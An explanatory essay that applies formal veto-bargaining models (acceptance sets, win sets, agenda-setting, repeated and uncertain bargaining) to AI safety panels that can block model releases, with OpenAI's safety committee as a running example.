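# When veto power turns into agenda-setting and effective command

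## What separates blocking, setting the agenda and commanding?

A veto is the power to stop a proposal, and many bodies hold it without the right to make proposals. A president can refuse a bill, voters can turn down a budget, and a legislature can reject a treaty that it may not amend. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, treat these as one kind of bargaining, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. The proposer is the only side that can put an option forward, and the blocking body is the side that must consent to it.

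AI oversight now also includes bodies that can block decisions. Suppose a safety panel must agree before a developer releases a new model. The panel can refuse the release but has no authority to redesign the product, pick the customers or write the safeguards. If it can keep refusing until the developer offers exactly what the panel wanted, the panel decides what is released, even though the developer formally makes the choice and drafts the proposals.

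OpenAI has a panel roughly like this one. Fortune (2025) reported that the computer scientist Zico Kolter leads a four-person committee there that can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee may require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is somewhat more than a right of refusal, because a power to require particular measures is partly a power to design. The panel in the example that follows is weaker and can only answer yes or no.

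### A release on a scale from 0 to 1

Releases can be placed on a scale from 0, meaning no release, to 1, meaning a release as broad as the developer wants. A value of 0.3 might mean access for a few hundred vetted customers, and 0.6 a public product without its most dangerous functions. Real releases differ in more than one respect, but a single scale is enough to distinguish blocking, setting the agenda and commanding.

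Each party has an ideal point, the option it likes best on the scale. The developer's is 1, and the panel's, written v, lies between 0 and 1. Both parties have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each likes an option less the further it lies from its ideal point in either direction. This excludes, for example, a panel that would welcome a tiny release or a full one but nothing in the middle. Single-peaked preferences alone do not determine how the panel compares an option below v with one above it. *Veto Games* (Miller, 2000) also makes the usual assumption that only distance counts, so a panel at 0.3 likes 0.2 and 0.4 equally.

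The fallback is what happens if the panel refuses the proposal. In the example it is 0, no release. Much of the literature calls this point the status quo, though Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, concedes that "default outcome" would be more exact. The two can differ. If a refusal lets the developer keep selling an older model that can do many of the same tasks, the fallback lies above 0 even without a new release.

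From the ideal point and the fallback one can work out the panel's acceptance set, which contains every option the panel likes at least as well as the fallback. Cameron and McCarty give the formula. With the fallback at q and the ideal point at v, above q, the acceptance set runs from q to 2v − q. The panel stands at a distance of v − q from the fallback, and it will put up with the same distance on the far side. With q = 0 the set runs from 0 to 2v, or to the end of the scale if 2v exceeds 1. A panel at 0.3 would therefore accept 0.6, a release twice as broad as it would like, because having no release at all would be just as bad in its eyes. (At exactly 0.6 the panel is indifferent, and by convention it then accepts.)

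The doubling assumes that a step above 0.3 troubles the panel as much as a step below it. If each step above troubled the panel twice as much, the upper edge would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. Safety panels may well be like that, in which case the symmetrical numbers overstate what they would accept. The argument has the same structure either way.

### Veto players and the win set

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) built a theory of whole political systems from these parts. He defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker who must agree before the status quo can change. For ordinary legislation, Greece has one veto player, the parliament. The United States has three (the House, the Senate and the president), leaving aside the rules for overriding a presidential veto. Tsebelis proposed comparing countries by who their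 veto players are and how far apart their positions are, and giving less weight to labels such as "presidential" and "parliamentary".

His central concept is the win set, the options that every party with a right of consent would accept in place of the fallback. Because the win set is the overlap of these parties' acceptance sets, an additional veto player can shrink it or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. The new player cannot restore an option that another party has already rejected.

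Suppose a release needs the consent of both the developer's own safety committee, whose ideal point is 0.3, and a government reviewer, whose ideal point is 0.45. With the fallback at 0, the committee accepts anything from 0 to 0.6 and the reviewer anything from 0 to 0.9. The developer is also a veto player, since it can decline to propose anything, but it prefers any release to none and so removes no options. The win set therefore runs from 0 to 0.6, the stricter panel's limit. A proposal of 0.7 would satisfy the reviewer but fail in the committee.

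Taking away the reviewer's veto would change nothing. Tsebelis calls a player "absorbed" when its ideal point lies between those of the others, as the reviewer's 0.45 lies between the committee's 0.3 and the developer's 1. A party prefers a proposal to a lower fallback exactly when its ideal point lies above the midpoint of the two. For a proposal of 0.5, the midpoint is 0.25. If the committee at 0.3 is above that midpoint, the reviewer at 0.45 must be too, so the reviewer will never refuse what the committee has accepted. Adding ten more reviewers between 0.3 and 1 would leave the limit at 0.6, as long as they all judge from the same facts. Adding a single panel with its ideal point at 0 would shrink the win set to the fallback alone. The strictness of a review therefore depends far more on where the strictest approver stands than on how many approvers there are.

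Tsebelis predicts that large policy changes will be rare where veto players are many and far apart in their policy preferences. His 2002 book supports this with evidence from laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies, where countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often. American evidence fits less easily, since the political scientist David Mayhew found no real difference in the number of significant laws between years when one party controlled Congress and the presidency and years when control was divided. Tsebelis answers that sixty senators must vote to end a filibuster, the Senate practice of prolonging debate to block a bill, so the minority party nearly always has a veto, whoever is president. This reply is plausible, and it also shows that the predictions depend heavily on identifying the right veto players, who may not all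 appear on the formal list of approvers.

Tsebelis also leaves out cases in which a player accepts a bad option in return for a favour on another issue, because such trades make almost any outcome acceptable to somebody. This limits how well the theory applies to AI, since a developer that could offer a reviewing government something it wants on another issue might get well past 0.6.

### Preventing, proposing and commanding

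The win set shows what could pass, but predicting what will pass also requires knowing who makes the proposal. Tsebelis considers two veto players and shows that whichever one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks its favourite among the options the other would accept. On the release scale, with a single panel at 0.45, a developer that makes the offer gets 0.9. If the panel made the offer, it would get 0.45, since the developer would rather have that than nothing. The right to propose therefore changes the outcome by 0.45. With a much stricter panel, at 0.1, the outcomes are 0.2 and 0.1, a difference of only 0.1. The agenda setter gains most when the win set is large, and if the win set contains only the fallback, it makes no difference who proposes.

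A body that can only block changes can prevent any outcome it likes less than the fallback. The panel at 0.3, for example, can keep the fallback of 0 instead of accepting 0.7. This protection holds only while the proposer has no way around the veto. When President François Mitterrand of France refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances, the majority brought the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

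Agenda-setting power is the ability to choose which options come up for decision. Tsebelis uses the term in this procedural sense, not the looser one in which a president "sets the agenda" by making speeches. He argues that the American Congress has more power over legislation than the president because Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or refuse it. His example is the Clinton administration's draft health care law, which congressional committees rewrote in so many contradictory ways that its backers gave up the project. Tsebelis traces the distinction between veto power and agenda-setting power to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the plebs had become objects of contempt because they could protest by veto while others held the executive power.

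Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals to a voting body, adapting each to the results of earlier votes, gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, provided the range of possible policies is rich enough. A lone panel with an absolute veto is better protected than the voters in that model because it can refuse every proposal and keep the default, but the veto does not by itself get the panel the outcome it wants.

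A blocking body has effective command when it can obtain its own ideal point even though others formally make the proposals. For the panel at 0.3, that would mean getting 0.3 from a developer that wants 1 and knows the panel prefers anything up to 0.6 to no release. If the panel had only a veto, the developer could push the outcome up to 0.6.

### What would count as evidence of command

Suppose that the developer proposes 0.8, the panel, whose ideal point is 0.3, refuses, and the developer then proposes 0.6, which the panel accepts. The panel has cut the release by a quarter, but it is no better off than if it had kept refusing, because 0.6 and 0 are equally far from 0.3. A developer that knew the panel's ideal point would have proposed 0.6 in the first place. The refusal only corrected the developer's misjudgement (perhaps it had taken the panel to be at 0.4). An outsider who sees the outcome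 change after a refusal therefore can't tell from that alone whether the panel has command or an ordinary veto.

Counting refusals does not help tell these powers apart either. Cameron and McCarty show that when all parties know one another's preferences, no vetoes occur, because the proposer adjusts its offer beforehand. A panel that never refuses a release may therefore be shaping all of them or none.

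A better test begins with the panel's ideal point, which the observer has to establish independently of the outcome, for instance from criteria the panel published before it saw the proposal. An observer who infers the ideal point from the release the panel approved will find command every time. The ideal point must also differ from the developer's and from the fallback. A panel that wants no release can get its way by refusing, without any command. Even a fallback close to the ideal point can mislead because, as Miller points out, the proposer then has so little room that the outcome will be close to what the vetoing party wants. With the fallback at 0.2, a panel at 0.3 accepts only options between 0.2 and 0.4, so it cannot end up more than 0.1 from its ideal point, however weak it is otherwise.

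The strongest evidence would come from comparing cases. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the panel's ideal point moves from 0.3 to 0.4. Under command, the outcome also moves from 0.3 to 0.4. Under a bare veto, with the developer proposing the most the panel will accept, it moves from 0.6 to 0.8. Because the outcome responds to the panel's wishes in both cases, a response alone proves little. If the panel's ideal point instead stays at 0.3 and the fallback rises from 0 to 0.1, the outcome drops from 0.6 to 0.5 under a bare veto but stays at 0.3 under command. An outcome that moves one for one with the panel's ideal point and does not change with the fallback would therefore be good evidence of command, though a single episode can hardly show this pattern.

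One also has to rule out that the developer changed its own mind. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company acted on concerns its own researchers had raised, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On the release scale, the developer's ideal point shifted. An observer who saw only the delay and knew that a safety committee existed might easily have credited the committee.

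The public record on that committee is thin. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony that Kolter gave in court in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is evidence that the committee can block releases and that OpenAI complies. It doesn't show whether the models released later were the ones the committee would have chosen, ones it could only tolerate, or much the same models a few weeks late. The report urges OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. Disclosing what the committee wanted before each delay, along with what OpenAI then released, would help show whether the committee has effective command.

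## How much does a single veto win?

The simplest kind of veto bargaining ends after one offer and one answer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, solved this case with local budgets in mind. By a count they cite, 22 American states required a referendum on local school taxes and budgets. Typically an agency or committee proposed a figure, which voters could pass or reject but not change.

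Economists usually expected such votes to produce the spending that the median voter wanted, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they would spend. Romer and Rosenthal replied that this requires competition between proposals. If only one body can propose, the median voter has no better offer to hold out for. They assumed a proposer who wants to spend as much as possible, though not necessarily out of self-interest. A school superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the town, and a developer that wants the broadest possible release may be just as sincere.

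The model assumes one vote, full knowledge of everybody's preferences and a fallback that the proposer cannot change. Rosenthal later conceded in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Relaxing the assumptions can change the answer a great deal, but readers need the basic model to see why.

### Working backwards from the panel's answer

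On the release scale, the fallback is 0, the developer's ideal point is 1 and the panel's is v. Solving the game starts with the last decision, which is the panel's. Its acceptance set runs from 0 to 2v, because a release at 2v is as far from its ideal point as no release is.

The developer can work this out too. A proposal above 2v brings a refusal and no release, while any proposal up to 2v goes through. Since the developer prefers broader releases, it proposes exactly 2v, unless 2v is more than 1, in which case it proposes 1 and gets everything it wants:

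- if v is between 0 and 1/2, the outcome is 2v;
- if v is above 1/2, the outcome is 1.

Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) give the same solution on the same scale in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, and add that a blocking body with an ideal point at or below 0 gets 0.

For a panel at 0.3, the outcome is 0.6. The panel is no better off than it would be with no release, at 0, and the developer keeps the whole benefit of the agreement. If the panel could propose and the developer could only accept or refuse, the outcome would be 0.3.

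Without a veto, the developer would release at 1, which is 0.7 from the panel's ideal point. The veto reduces that distance by 0.4, to 0.3, and the right to propose would remove the rest. For any panel whose ideal point v is below 1/2, the veto brings the outcome closer to v by 1 − 2v, and the right to propose would bring it closer by a further v.

| Panel's ideal point | Release without a veto | Release with a veto | Release if the panel proposes | Panel's gain from the veto | Further gain from proposing |
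|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The veto is worth most to the strictest panels. A panel at 0.5 would like a release half as broad as the developer's, but it gets nothing from the veto because the developer knows the panel would accept a full release rather than none. Such a panel has the most to gain from a right to propose.

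Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, shows that a panel with a veto could get 0.3 if it could bind itself in advance to refuse everything else. The developer would then have to choose between 0.3 and nothing, and would propose 0.3. But if the panel could only threaten to refuse, the developer could test the threat by offering 0.59. The panel slightly prefers 0.59 to no release, so it would regret carrying out the threat. Miller doubts that executives have a clear way to make such threats believable.

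The panel also usually can't produce the option it wants by itself. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, compare the blocking body to a manager who knows what kind of candidate she wants but lacks the time or expertise to find one, so she depends on a search committee. They add that a salesperson can always claim that a product is out of stock. Similarly, a developer could tell a safety panel that a narrower release is technically impractical, and a panel without its own engineers would struggle to prove otherwise.

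### Influence on the outcome without any benefit

When the panel's ideal point is below 1/2, the release moves twice as far as that point does. But if the developer's ideal point falls from 1 to 0.9, the release for a panel at 0.3 stays at 0.6. The panel seems to be in charge if we judge by whose wishes the outcome follows.

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) defines a player's power as how much the outcome changes relative to a slight change in that player's preferences. In the region where the outcome is 2v, the blocking side has a power of 2 and the proposer has none. The paper also considers a proposer and five voters, four of whom must agree, with all ideal points drawn at random between 0 and 1. On average, the voters as a body have a power of 0.75 and the proposer has 0.625.

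This is a sensible way to measure influence, but it shows little about who benefits. As the panel's ideal point moves from 0.3 to 0.35, its distance from the release also grows from 0.3 to 0.35, and at both positions the panel is no better off than with no release. A panel with effective command would be in a stronger position but would score lower, only 1, because the release would move exactly as far as its ideal point.

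*Strategic Power in the European Union* (Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, 1999) measures power by the average distance between a player's ideal point and the outcome. Napel and Widgrén object that this distance measures success, which can be a matter of luck. In their example, a group of boys votes each afternoon on what its leader proposes. The leader's little brother has no vote but usually likes what the leader likes, so by average distance he counts as more powerful than the boys who vote.

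For a single release, too, comparing the outcome with the fallback shows what each side gained better than measuring its distance from its ideal point. A release at 0.6 is 0.6 closer to the developer's ideal point than the fallback is, but no closer to the panel's. Distance alone makes the panel look like the winner, because the release is 0.3 from the panel's ideal point and 0.4 from the developer's.

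### How the fallback decides what the panel gets

So far a refusal has meant no release. With a fallback q somewhere else on the scale, the solution that Cameron and McCarty give has two parts. If q is below the panel's ideal point, the developer proposes 2v − q, or 1 if that is less. If q is at or above the panel's ideal point, the panel will accept nothing broader than q, so the developer proposes nothing and q stays in place. For a panel at 0.3:

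- with a fallback of 0, the outcome is 0.6;
- with a fallback of 0.2, the outcome is 0.4;
- with a fallback of 0.6, nothing changes and the outcome is 0.6.

The release is 0.6 whether the fallback is 0 or 0.6. When the fallback is 0, the panel accepts 0.6 to avoid having no release. It would prefer less than 0.6 when that is the fallback, but it has no proposal to vote on. In all three cases the outcome is exactly as far from 0.3 as the fallback is. Unless the developer can get its full release, a bare veto leaves the panel exactly as well off as the fallback would. Such a panel would gain more from a better fallback than from any number of additional vetoes.

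Romer and Rosenthal proved the general version for voters. As long as the fallback lies below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the spending the proposer can get approved, and usually increases it, because voters lose more by rejecting the proposal. They saw a possible test in Oregon, where the amount a school district could levy without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916, and were already preparing to test the prediction on school budgets.

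The fallback need not be a point on the same scale as the proposal. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge and asks the voters to approve the cost. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on a new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one, provided the new bridge is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

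A safety panel could be in the same position. Suppose its ideal point is 0.3, and refusing a release would drive customers to a less careful competitor. If the panel considers that as bad as a release 0.5 away from its ideal point, it will accept anything up to 0.8. The developer's model is no safer than before, and the panel accepts more only because refusing would now lead to a worse outcome.

This gives developers a reason to make refusal worse for the panel, or to make it look worse. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law generally fixes the fallback, but a developer may have some control over it. Suppose an older model at 0.2 is still on sale. The panel at 0.3 would approve a new release of at most 0.4. If the developer retires the older model before asking for approval, the fallback drops to 0 and the panel will approve up to 0.6.

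Strict-sounding rules can have the same effect. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills for "zero-base" budgeting, under which federal programmes would have to justify their funding from nothing every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies. If most legislators were unwilling to let a programme end, an agency that controlled the proposal could use the threat of a zero budget to get a larger one. For important programmes, they argued, a fallback budget above zero would control spending better.

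The equivalent rule for AI would be "no release without approval". Suppose that the law instead gave the developer an automatic right to a limited release at 0.2 and required approval only for anything broader. With a panel at 0.3, the final release would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The automatic right would help any panel between 0.1 and 0.6 in this way. It would harm a panel below 0.1, and a panel at 0 would have to live with a release of 0.2 that it could otherwise have prevented. Which rule is stricter in practice therefore depends on how much the panel minds having no release, something lawmakers may not know when they write the rule. (For voting bodies that face a long series of proposals, the starting default may not matter at all, as Ali and colleagues showed.)

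### Refusing a release and withdrawing one

A panel whose preferred outcome is 0, with a fallback of 0, can get its way with its veto alone by refusing everything. The same is true of a body that believes a certain training run should not happen at all, if the run cannot start without its consent. The developer can offer nothing in exchange, because the body prefers refusing to every possible proposal.

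This success comes entirely from the fallback. If a model is already available at 0.6, the same panel with the same veto has to accept 0.6, because it can stop the developer from expanding access but cannot reduce existing access.

Many oversight powers apply mainly to new releases. The authority of OpenAI's safety committee, for example, covers model launches, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Such a power is strongest before launch, because afterward the model stays available if nobody acts. Suppose a panel approves a release at 0.6, its ideal point, and researchers then discover a dangerous capability that lowers the panel's ideal point to 0.3. If the panel can veto only new releases, its change of mind has no effect, because the developer doesn't need to propose anything.

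If the panel can order the model off the market, it can lower the fallback from 0.6 to 0, and the developer then needs the panel's consent to bring the model back. The panel may still gain nothing. If its ideal point is 0.3, the developer proposes a relaunch at 0.6, the panel accepts, and the release is as broad as it was before the order. Had the model been available at 0.9, the withdrawal would have brought it down to 0.6 and halved the panel's distance from its ideal point. A power to withdraw thus extends to existing models the limit of 2v that a veto sets on new ones. A developer that expected the order would cut the release to 0.6 beforehand, and the panel would never need to issue it.

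The panel has much more power if it can choose how far to cut. If it can order an existing release reduced to 0.3, its ideal point, that becomes the fallback, and the panel will refuse any change the developer proposes. The panel then has effective command over that model, although it has never drafted a release plan. The strength of a withdrawal power, such as the one the US government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026, therefore depends heavily on whether the authority can order partial restrictions or must choose between full access and none.

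Withdrawal can also become harder to use over time. Customers who have built their work around a model lose more when it is withdrawn than they would have if it had never been released. If the panel at 0.3 therefore considers a withdrawal as bad as a release 0.5 from its ideal point, it will not withdraw a model at 0.8, even though it would have refused anything above 0.6 before launch.

### Why a record without refusals proves little

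Every row of the table above describes a panel that never refuses anything, because the developer already knows what it will accept. The panel at 0.7 approves full releases, which its veto does nothing to limit. The panel at 0.3 also approves every proposal, but the developer has already cut each one by 40 per cent. The panel at 0 receives no proposals. An outsider who counted refusals therefore could not tell a useless veto from one that prevents every release.

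Miller therefore attributes the influence to the veto's existence and expected use. He compares proposers who look ahead with proposers who propose what they like best. A short-sighted developer would propose 1 to the panel at 0.3, be refused and end up with nothing, although both sides would have preferred a release at 0.5. Here the refusal is a sign that the developer failed to anticipate the panel, and the panel gains nothing from it.

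The problem applies to OpenAI's committee. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted or mitigated a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...*. An answer of "never" could have meant that the committee approved whatever the company proposed, or that the company had shaped every proposal to suit the committee's known views. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, which shows that the company did not always anticipate its objections, but not how much the committee changed the releases it never delayed.

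Refusals do occur when the developer is unsure what the panel will accept. Kim and colleagues calculate the best single offer for a proposer who knows only that the panel's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that ends at 1. If the proposer's losses grow with the square of the distance from its own ideal point, the best offer is 2/3. When the range starts at 0, a panel whose ideal point is below 1/3 refuses this offer, so one proposal in three fails.

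If the developer then learned each panel's exact position, refusals would stop, but many panels would be worse off. A panel whose ideal point is 0.4 accepts the offer of 2/3, which is about 0.27 away. A developer that knew the panel's position would offer 0.8, which is 0.4 away. Refusals may therefore fall because the developer has learned what each panel will accept, not because its proposals have become more cautious.

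The panel can get its ideal point when the proposer is uncertain what that point is. Kartik and colleagues let the proposer offer a menu of options instead of just one. They prove that if lower ideal points between 0 and 1 are at least as likely as higher ones, and the proposer does not seek risk, its best menu contains everything from 0 to 1. The panel at 0.3 then picks 0.3. To see why this menu is best, suppose the developer removed the options between 0.2 and 0.4. Panels just above 0.2 would choose 0.2, and panels just below 0.4 would choose 0.4. The developer would gain nothing on average and would face more risk.

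The panel loses this advantage as the developer learns more. If the developer knows that the panel's ideal point is at least 0.2, it does better to drop every option below 0.4, because even a panel at 0.2 would accept 0.4. The panel at 0.3 then has to settle for 0.4. Publishing a panel's criteria would help outsiders check whether the panel has command, but it would also help the developer work out how little it needs to concede.

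When the full menu is on offer, no panel between 0 and 1 has a reason to refuse. An unbroken record of approvals could therefore come from a panel that always got exactly what it wanted or from one whose veto made no difference.

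## Does saying no again and again win more?

With a single yes-or-no vote, a panel whose ideal point is 0.3 ends up with a release at 0.6. But most real panels can refuse more than once. Each refusal delays the developer, who comes back with a revised plan that the panel can also refuse. It seems that a panel willing to keep refusing could push the release down towards 0.3.

*Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo, 2002) examines this situation in American politics, where often only one side can make formal proposals but can make as many as it likes. Primo found that if the two sides know each other's preferences, the number of rounds doesn't affect the outcome. The panel at 0.3 gets 0.6 whether there is one round, a hundred or no limit. Repeated refusals can win more only when the developer is unsure what the panel wants, and even then they sometimes win nothing.

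### Known preferences and any number of rounds

Suppose a developer can make two proposals, a month apart. A refusal leaves the fallback of 0 in place for that month, and an approved release stays in force from then on. In the second month the two sides play the ordinary one-round game, so the developer will propose 0.6 and the panel will accept.

If the panel refuses in the first month, it spends that month at 0 and the next at 0.6, both 0.3 from its ideal point. If it accepts a release at b, it spends both months at b. It therefore accepts whenever b is within 0.3 of its ideal point, as it would in a single round, and the developer proposes 0.6 immediately. Cameron and McCarty sketch the proof and show that the weight the panel gives to the second month makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. The same reasoning works for three months or thirty, even if one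 side is more patient than the other.

Threatening endless refusal does not win the panel more, even though the threat looks more promising when there is no last round to work backwards from. Suppose the panel announces that it will refuse everything except 0.3, and that a benefit arriving one round later is worth 10 per cent less to it. The best it can get by refusing is a release at 0.3 in the next round, which is worth 0.3 to the panel compared with no release, or 0.27 after the wait. A release at 0.33 today is also worth 0.27, so the panel has no reason to refuse it, and the developer never has to go below 0.33. The best the panel can hope for in the next round is then also 0.33, so it should accept 0.357 today. Repeating the step gives 0.381, then 0.403, and the sequence converges to 0.6.

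Primo's own explanation is that neither side has a way to punish the other. In many repeated games, the players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to make each other worse off later. Here each side can already hold the other to the fallback, the panel by refusing and the developer by not proposing, so neither can threaten anything worse.

The chain of reasoning never starts if the panel loses nothing by waiting, because 0.3 next year is then as good to it as 0.3 today. Cameron and McCarty mention that other outcomes may be possible in this case and call it a technical curiosity. The case is extreme, but a safety panel may come closer to it than a president with a four-year term. If the panel loses only 0.1 per cent by waiting a round, the argument takes nearly 700 steps to move the offer halfway from 0.3 to 0.6. Real executives and officials may not reason that far, or expect each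 other to.

### What a refusal tells an uncertain developer

When the developer does not know the panel's ideal point, it can learn about it from a refusal, and the panel can try to exploit that. Cameron and McCarty work through a two-round example in which the fallback is 0 and the developer's ideal point is 1. The panel is either strict, with an ideal point of 0.25, or moderate, with an ideal point of 0.6, and only the panel knows which. A strict panel accepts anything up to 0.5, while a moderate one prefers a full release to none.

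With a single round, the developer chooses between proposing 0.5, which either panel would accept, and 1, which only a moderate panel would accept. It proposes 1 if the chance of a strict panel is at most one half.

Now let the developer make a second proposal after a refusal, subject to a breakdown risk, the chance that the refusal ends the bargaining and leaves the fallback in place. (The developer might cancel the product, for instance.) Suppose that the developer opens with 1 and will come down to 0.5 if the panel refuses. A moderate panel can accept 1, which is 0.4 from its ideal point. If it refuses, it ends up with no release, 0.6 away, with probability r, and otherwise gets 0.5, which is only 0.1 away. Its expected distance after a refusal is

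0.6r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.5r.

Refusing leaves the panel closer to its ideal point on average than accepting, which leaves it 0.4 away, whenever the breakdown risk r is below 0.6. At a risk of 0.2, the average distance after refusing is 0.2, half the distance after accepting. So the panel refuses a full release even though it prefers one to the fallback. This is strategic rejection, refusing an acceptable option in the hope of a better one.

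When the breakdown risk is above 0.6, a moderate panel accepts full release at once and only a strict panel refuses. A refusal therefore shows that the panel is strict, and the developer lowers its proposal to 0.5. The developer is also bolder at first, because a refusal no longer always ends the bargaining. At a breakdown risk of 0.6, it proposes full release (1) first as long as the chance of a strict panel is no more than 0.625.

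When the breakdown risk is below 0.6, a refusal becomes ambiguous. Suppose the risk is 0.2 and the developer thinks one panel in five is strict. If moderate panels always accepted 1, the developer would treat every refusal as proof of strictness and concede, so a moderate panel would do better to refuse. If moderate panels always refused, the developer would learn nothing from a refusal and would propose 1 again, so a moderate panel would have done better to accept the first time.

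The stable result lies in between, with moderate panels refusing a quarter of the time. After a refusal, the developer therefore thinks the panel is equally likely to be strict or moderate, and concedes 0.5 only one time in six. At that rate, a moderate panel is 0.4 from its ideal point on average whether it accepts or refuses, so it gains nothing from its strategic refusals. The developer does worse than with a single round, because some releases that a moderate panel would have approved now collapse.

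The result is unusually stark because the example allows only two possible panels. Cameron and McCarty report that when the blocking body's ideal point could lie anywhere in a range, the proposer makes concessions after a refusal, and some blocking bodies refuse strategically to get them.

The political scientist Charles Cameron argued that important bills are less likely than minor ones to die after a veto, because powerful backers bring them back. He therefore expected presidents to veto important bills more often, win smaller concessions on them, and be more likely to veto them a second time. He expected vetoes of important bills to become rarer near the end of a legislative session, when a president has no further round in which to profit from looking strict. His data on postwar vetoes largely support the model. If the reasoning carries over to AI, strategic rejection is most tempting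 when the product is a developer's flagship model, which the developer will almost certainly resubmit, and least tempting when it is a minor product that the developer might drop after a refusal.

### Building a reputation across separate releases

A panel that will judge many releases can also refuse one to improve the terms of the next. McCarty (1997), in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, modelled this for a president and a Congress dealing with two separate bills. Each bill gets one vote and the president's ideal point stays the same, so Congress can learn something about how he will respond to the second bill from what he does with the first.

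Suppose the developer will submit two models, each for a single vote, to either the strict or the moderate panel from the last example. It will propose 1 for the second model if it believes the panel is moderate and 0.5 if it believes the panel is strict. Looking strict therefore brings a moderate panel 0.3 closer to its ideal point on the second model. Refusing a full release of the first model leaves that panel 0.2 further from its ideal point (0.6 away instead of 0.4), so the refusal is worth making if it convinces the developer that the panel is strict.

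The developer can anticipate this and propose 0.9 for the first model. The moderate panel would lose 0.3 by refusing, which equals the value of the reputation, so it accepts. Accepting reveals that the panel is moderate, and the developer then proposes 1 for the second model. If the developer thinks one panel in five is strict, 0.9 is its best first proposal. The moderate panel gets a better deal on the first model only because it could have refused, and it loses that advantage on the second.

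McCarty calls the early concessions a "honeymoon period" and predicts that the president's influence declines afterwards. The effect should appear only when the president and Congress are likely to be far apart, since a Congress that expects to agree with the president has little to fear from a veto. McCarty tested this with presidential support scores, which measure how often members of Congress vote as the president wants. Cameron and McCarty report that these scores fell over a president's time in office when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, but not when one party held both. In another study, McCarty and Keith Poole found a honeymoon effect using estimates of the bills' positions. The support scores are indirect evidence, because presidents can lose support for many reasons. But ordinary fatigue with a president would presumably lower the scores under one-party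 government too, so the contrast makes McCarty's explanation more convincing.

A reputation can last longer when there are more than two decisions. Schmidt's *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* studies a seller whose costs the buyer doesn't know. Until just before the end of the game, the seller can credibly threaten to refuse any price below the highest costs he might have. By analogy, a moderate panel with a long series of releases ahead of it might get 0.5 on nearly all of them. That would be close to its ideal point of 0.6, but only by coincidence. A panel that builds a reputation gets the terms of the panel it imitates, and 0.5 is the most that a strict panel would accept.

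Reputation can also become a burden when a body deals with several parties at once, as a government reviewer does with several developers. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player in simultaneous disputes with two opponents. Any of the three might be stubborn, meaning that they never give in. Everyone sees who concedes, and the central player is either stubborn in both disputes or in neither, so if she gives in to one opponent, the other learns that she isn't stubborn.

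If the central player starts with a reputation at least as strong as each opponent's, linking the disputes makes no difference. If one opponent has the strongest reputation, that opponent can wait at first while the other two wear each other down. The central player never does better than she would in two separate disputes. When her reputation lies between those of her opponents, she does worse and the weaker opponent does better. These disputes are over fixed shares and either side can concede, so they resemble a veto only loosely. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer facing one notoriously stubborn developer may give better terms to the others as well.

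### Unlimited rounds and the Coase conjecture

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) provides the clearest case of a veto turning into command. In its model, the proposer does not know the blocking body's ideal point and can keep making proposals indefinitely. The paper compares this model with an older argument about sellers.

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase considered the US government as the only seller of federal land. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains why the government may not be able to charge a high monopoly price. Once the keenest buyers have paid that price, the government will want to lower it to sell to the rest. Buyers foresee this and wait, so the government competes with its own later offers. The Coase conjecture is that if almost nothing is lost by waiting for another offer,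 the price drops almost at once to what the least keen buyer would pay.

In an example from Wolitzky, the seller makes every offer and the buyer can only say yes or no. The buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who could make only one offer would ask 0.5. If the seller can keep making offers and each round of delay takes one per cent off the value of a deal, the opening price is about 0.09. If each round takes off a hundredth of a per cent, the opening price is about 0.01, and the buyer gets nearly all the value of the deal.

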